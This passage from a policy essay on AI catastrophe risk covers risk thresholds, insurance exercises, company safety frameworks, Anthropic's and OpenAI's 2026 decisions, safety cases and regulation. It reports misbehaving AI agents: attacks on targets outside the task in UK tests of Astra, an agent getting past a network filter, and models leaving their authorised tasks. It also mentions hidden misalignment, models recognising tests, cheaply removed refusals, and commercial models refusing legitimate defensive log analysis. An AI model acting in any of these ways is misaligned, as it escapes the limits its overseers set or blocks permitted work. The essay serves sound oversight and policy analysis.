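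Casper expects the attackers to use either a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed model that its developer has protected badly. A developer that controls all access to a model can leave dangerous material out of its training, train it to refuse harmful requests, and monitor conversations and users. These measures together make consistent misuse very difficult. But anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and Casper says a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000 models already altered this way.

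He also thinks open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. If so, a dangerous ability in a closed model is a useful signpost, because hospitals and power companies would have roughly half a year to prepare before attackers could download something similar.

Casper says in the interview that an attack will happen eventually, and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two. He bases this forecast on how AI abilities have spread so far. The pre-mortem can't support it, because it starts from the assumption that the attack has happened. People can accept his list of weak points without accepting his dates.

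A team may also imagine only the attack it already fears. Casper mainly discusses biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which AI companies also test for. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, who said the group had used AI to make bombs deadlier and to study failed attacks. None of these uses had led to a mass-casualty attack of the kind AI safety experts fear. The interviews suggest that the team should repeat the exercise, this time imagining an attack with an ordinary bomb.

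### Asking insurers to cost a disaster

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes using for AI an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes a fictional terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost. The exercise is part of a programme Congress created in 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks.

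In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia and disable a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims, then how much of the total they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year, which is very little for estimates that no war game has produced.

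These insurers estimate how much an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. The estimated loss is enough to show who would go bankrupt and what the government would owe, but insurers also need the probability to set a price. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants would cost more than $240 billion. The average loss would be more than $240 million a year if this happened once in 1,000 years, or more than $24 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years.

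*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier way to fill this gap. Teams of writers would keep inventing AI catastrophe scenarios, and separate teams of underwriters would estimate the damage and probability of each. Repeating this would gradually reduce the number of disasters nobody has imagined, although the probabilities would still be judgements about events with no precedent.

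One argument in favour, made in the 2026 essay, is that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears because it gives less weight to implausible disasters. Underwriters could do this if they were estimating probabilities, but not if they were answering the Treasury's question, because they would then have to cost whatever scenario it gave them, however far-fetched.

The essay admits that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make its cost much harder to estimate than that of an explosion in Virginia. It argues that the damage would still often resemble what insurers already study, such as an epidemic or a cyber attack, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. But the evidence is incomplete even for terrorism. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018), in *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*, still called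 the terrorism insurance programme somewhat untested 16 years after it began.

A version for AI would also have to count uninsured losses, since an insurer whose policies exclude AI could truthfully report zero losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, which would supply some of the missing data on how often they happen.

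### When precaution does harm

Safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), they first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open model run on their own machines. A rule against open models might have slowed the defence.

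The paper doesn't claim that open models would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted alternative ready for work that those safeguards block.

Critics of precaution also point to the benefits it delays, which could be very large if AI speeds up medicine or science. In the company's case, suppose stopping a benign system would lose benefits worth 1,000 instead of 50. Stopping would then make sense only if a hazard were at least 93% likely, and delaying would be the minimax regret choice. But the case for testing first would be as strong as before, because deploying at once would still be best only if a hazard were less than 1.1% likely.

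The critics' case is much stronger if delay does serious harm. If patients were waiting for the system and delaying a benign one meant a loss of 200, deploying at once would be best as long as the chance of a catastrophe was below about 18%. The person who says 2% would want to deploy and the person who says 20% would want to test, so their disagreement about the probability would matter again. Disputes about precaution are therefore often about how much a few months' delay matters, which is usually easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe.

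Some precautions can be taken without delaying AI development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to protect itself against disaster however AI develops and to keep its long-term options open, without trying to slow progress. Backup systems for hospitals and practised emergency plans fit that advice. Such measures have their own costs and can't make up for an AI system that nobody can stop, but they don't require anyone to give up a useful product.

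### Acting early or late

Officials who act early have little evidence and may block something harmless. If they wait, they will know more, but the harm may already have happened and the remaining options may be worse. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-assisted terrorist attack could lead to hasty, heavy-handed regulation, which gives AI companies their own reason to want moderate rules sooner.

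The faster AI improves, the earlier officials have to act. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build. The ability will double three times in that year, so work on the safeguard has to start when the ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every two months, work has to start at one sixty-fourth, when almost everyone will find the evidence weak. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that AI that speeds up its own development would leave governments less time to adapt and make early preparation more urgent.

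Officials can ease this dilemma by first taking the steps that are cheap and easy to undo. They can decide now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis and which companies and foreign regulators it would call. Mengesha and colleagues consider both steps almost free, and in their pilot nearly every capability needed preparation before the crisis. Officials can also practise, as in the 52 exercises Girven describes, which a RAND team has run for policymakers and others to respond to crises involving artificial general intelligence. Expensive measures, such as halting a company's training, can wait for a signpost if it leaves enough time to act.

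This doesn't work for decisions that nobody can reverse. A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that once a model's weights are public, its risks spread irreversibly across borders and people can remove its safeguards fairly easily. The developer can't take the model back if warning signs appear later, so any testing that could change the decision has to happen before release.

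## How much AI risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Testing a model before release can prevent harm only if somebody has decided which results would stop the release. In nuclear power and aviation, regulators set such limits, often as probabilities. AI companies mostly set their own limits, usually on a model's abilities rather than on the harm it may cause. Laws in the European Union and several American states now make companies explain their limits, but don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

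### Limits in other industries

A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity above which a regulator or company refuses to accept a risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes two for American nuclear reactors. Operators must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the chance of a large release of radioactive material is below one in a million. If a country had 100 reactors and each only just met both limits, it would expect core damage once a century and a large release once in 10,000 years. The French limit for reactor failure is ten times as strict as the American one.

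*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration limit for aircraft, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 33 years to reach a billion hours.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive looks at the risk to each person. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it uses three bands:

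| Band | A person's yearly chance of death |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable if reduced as far as is reasonably practicable | Between the other two bands |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million |

The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them. In the middle band, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, the limit is a chance of about one in 5,000 a year.

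The two groups of forecasters in the 2022 tournament would fall in different parts of these bands. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Extinction would kill everyone, so these are also each person's yearly chances of dying that way. The superforecasters' figure is in the tolerable band, while the experts' is about four times the limit for the public. But British officials wrote the bands for workplaces, and a regulator that allows a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident with 50 deaths would hardly accept a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of human extinction.

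Other industries often got such rules only after a disaster. According to Behrens and Özcan, the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

### Why a probability limit isn't enough

Regulators add absolute requirements because an estimated probability can be wrong. An aircraft maker must show that its plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely engines fail. A reactor operator must show that emergency cooling would protect the core even if a coolant pipe broke and a safety system failed in the worst possible way at the same time. The reactor would still have this protection if pipes broke a hundred times more often than estimated.

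Absolute requirements have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the accidents regulators chose in advance. Touzet and colleagues note that this kind of analysis had struggled to predict accidents like Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined. A probabilistic analysis can examine thousands of such combinations. Touzet and colleagues found both methods in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and recommend both for AI.

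An absolute requirement for AI might be that staff can always shut an agent down, even if its monitoring has failed. It is hard to prove that a system meets this requirement, because developers can't calculate a model's behaviour as engineers can calculate how a reactor will cool. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. For now, absolute requirements are easier to check when they concern a model's surroundings, such as who can copy its files or which passwords an agent holds.

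### From a limit to a test

A company can't measure a 1% yearly chance of disaster directly. Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, translate such a limit into things a company can measure. Their framework has three parts:

- The **risk tolerance** is the level of risk that society is willing to accept.
- A **key risk indicator** measures danger, for example a model's score on a hacking test.
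- A **key control indicator** measures the strength of the safeguards, for example how often users get around them.

Any two of a model's capability, its safeguards and the acceptable level of risk determine the third. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

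Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of disaster per year, and a model's test score implies a 20% chance of disaster if criminals get unrestricted access to it. The safeguards must keep the chance of such access at or below 5%, because 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. If a better model raises the 20% to 50%, the limit on the chance of access falls to 2%. If the company can't achieve that, Campos and colleagues say it should stop development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a company may have to limit the model's abilities instead.

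They recommend doing most of this work before the main training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company with a release date to meet will be tempted to relax its limits.

The framework is weakest at converting test scores into probabilities, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge is still difficult. For example, they suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. If the experts estimate a probability of 20% when the true figure is 60%, safeguards that seem adequate will leave three times the tolerated risk.

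Campos and colleagues would prefer to eventually express the risk limit as probability multiplied by severity, the formula that Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. This formula can treat a rare, enormous loss like a common, small one. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity would avoid that.

Limiting each company's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If five companies each run an independent 1% annual risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% a year. A limit for society as a whole would have to be divided among the companies, and no single company can do that.

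### Risk tiers and capability thresholds

Risk tiers divide expected harm into bands and attach a response to each band in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests four: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Some safeguards would apply to every system in a tier, and others would move a system to a lower tier. A company shouldn't deploy a system that it can't bring down to an acceptable tier.

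Most AI companies use capability thresholds instead. Caputo and colleagues understand this choice, since testing an ability is easier than estimating the harm it would do. But a model may be weak at most tasks in a test and excellent at the one that matters, and testers may not find its full ability. Test results also don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

Capability thresholds also hide how much risk a company accepts. Two companies might apply the same safeguards at the same test score, one because it thinks the remaining risk is 0.1% and the other because it accepts a 5% risk. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly examine that tolerance.

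Caputo and colleagues would define risk tiers with numbers where possible, with scenarios where numbers are too unreliable, and with capabilities only where neither works. They think numbers work fairly well for cyber attacks, because attackers will break into weak systems before strong ones, and the early incidents will provide data. The possible outcomes of losing control of AI vary too widely for a good estimate of severity. For risks like that, the worst scenario could define the top tier, and partial versions of it could define the lower tiers.

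### Anthropic changes its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it won't stop developing a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

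Anthropic's stated reasons were the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. Neither is evidence that its models had become safer. The reasoning is still coherent, because holding back a model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equally capable one from another company. But if every company reasons this way, none of them holds back its models.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives the new policy qualified support. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't keep, but says the final effect depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change in advance but says it broke promises people had relied on. He expects this to make future agreements between companies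 and governments harder. Both points seem right. A promise that a company can withdraw when competition increases does little to limit risk, since that is when people most need it.

The new policy does give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks and has external reviewers assess them. Since April, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from its board, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. But according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the company's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

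### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, Zinner (2026) traces the decision through the company's filings for its share offering. A company can meet the threshold by having a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting AI to play a substantial part in doubling the pace of progress.

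Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2, which was the threshold. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly changes the danger, but it can change what a company is supposed to do, which is a weakness of any fixed threshold.

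On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it declared that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible. Acting on a forecast has an advantage here because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in a filing that it had missed such an acceleration before.

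Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, though. METR had unusually good access, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But Anthropic kept the forecasts for its future models out of METR's published account, so the public knows what Anthropic decided but can't fully assess its reasons. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

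Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to watch for threats from staff and from AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to adopting them alone.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. But Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed some releases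 because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. This is closer to what Campos and colleagues recommend, because release depended on the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic still decided how strong the safeguards had to be and how long the delay would last.

### OpenAI and the Astra models

In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of dangerous abilities, in cybersecurity. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, the first model to receive it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Two days later it began to release a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers was to get the full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

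Outsiders could check part of this decision. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). This supports OpenAI's view that Astra was dangerous. It doesn't show whether the release was safe, because that depended on the safeguards that were off during the test. The results became public more than three weeks after the release began.

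OpenAI paused training twice after its agents acted outside their limits. In August it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traced the second pause to an agent that got past a network filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites. When news agencies report different causes for a pause, outsiders will struggle to judge whether the company has fixed the problem.

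At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This is good evidence that internal tests can stop the release of a profitable product. Outsiders learned of the decision from the press and had no independent test to compare with OpenAI's.

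OpenAI may have since released a successor. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Techkoll is a Swedish site that uses AI to write its articles, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is correct, the important question is how the new model behaved in the tests that stopped the old one.

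### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear plants must submit one for the regulator to judge. It must list the hazards and show that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a similar structure to assess the danger that its models might act against people's wishes. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. One of the reviews in the report is by Claude, a member of the model family being assessed.

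Such an argument lets critics attack a particular claim, but it may not show whether the risk is below a limit. Suppose hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop it. If those terms mean 1% and 70%, the chance of hidden misalignment that safeguards don't stop is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 0.05 × 0.45 ≈ 2.3%. With a limit of 1%, the first reading could justify using the models and the second could justify stopping.

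A long argument is also less certain than the individual claims it depends on. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). To reach 95% overall, each claim would have to be about 99.5% certain. Few claims about the inner workings of an AI model are that certain. A safety case can reduce this problem by giving several separate reasons for the same conclusion, as long as those reasons don't share a flaw.

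Safety cases can also mislead the people who write them. Touzet and colleagues cite a warning from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, that these writers look for evidence of safety and overlook other evidence. She recommends that they try to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case doesn't estimate how likely or severe the risks are, so it should draw on a risk model and not replace one.

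### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules for accepting risk. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, such as cyber attacks or loss of control, and base them at least partly on the model's capabilities. It must explain why the risk would be acceptable at each tier, allow a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withdraw or hold back the model, or reduce the risks in other ways. The company chooses its own limit but must justify it to the European Commission's AI Office.

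Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover companies that haven't signed the Code.

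American rules are mainly about disclosure:

| Rule | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties of disclosure for the largest developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency about the risks of frontier AI | Passed in 2026 |
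| White House accord | Six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary since September 2026 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own published framework. That gives the framework some legal force, but the fine is tiny for a company as valuable as Anthropic. A company that finds a promise inconvenient can also change its framework and publish its reasons.

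GovAI notes that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This gave lawmakers something tested to build on, but it also means that the laws, like the frameworks, tend to rely on measuring capabilities rather than risk.

Dario Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation and wrote in June that it was time for binding rules modelled on the FAA. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test models for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model. In November he also called for risk assessments of models that companies use only internally. A rule that applied only at release would miss much of the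 risk from AI that does AI research, because a company can use such a model for months before selling it.

### Who should set the limit?

Developers know the most about their own models. METR needed weeks of privileged access to form even an uncertain view of Anthropic's progress. Companies can also revise a threshold in days when a test stops working, while a legislature may take years. Caputo and colleagues say the variety of company policies has encouraged experiments. A government that fixed a limit too early might commit everyone to a poor test, which companies would then train their models to pass.

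These are good reasons for developers to design the tests, but not for them to choose how much risk everyone else must bear. A company that builds a dangerous model receives much of the profit but would suffer only a small part of the possible harm. For example, according to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its filings that it would lose to its competitors unless it used AI to build better AI. Anthropic also decides whether that work has become too dangerous, and even honest managers would find it hard to judge this impartially.

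Competition makes the conflict worse. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind its competitors, but it would fall behind less if they had to wait too. Only a public authority can impose such a rule on unwilling companies, but a national authority can't impose it on foreign ones.

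Regulators have their own weaknesses. They may depend on the industry for expertise, give in to political pressure or ignore benefits to people abroad. Behrens and Özcan found that governments weigh a technology's benefits against its harms when they set risk limits for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine. Caputo and colleagues want the same for AI but say nobody can yet measure its benefits well enough. A regulator that counted only harm would tend to set the limit too low. Developers would tend to set it too high if they counted their own sales as a benefit to society.

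Touzet and colleagues outline what is probably the best division of the work. Developers would model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit those risk models, and a regulator would compare the results with a limit set in advance. Campos and colleagues argue that the limit should come from a democratic process, and that until one exists, companies should at least publish their own limits.

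A numerical limit alone would be hard to enforce today. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a system with an estimated risk of 0.5% might pose a risk of 0.05% or 5%, so a regulator couldn't tell whether it met a 1% limit. The regulator could require estimates to be well below the limit, but it would also need absolute requirements it can check now, such as secure storage of a model's files and outside tests of its safeguards before release. The burden of proof also matters. A nuclear operator that can't show its plant is safe doesn't get a licence, while an American AI company can generally release a model unless someone finds a legal reason to stop it.
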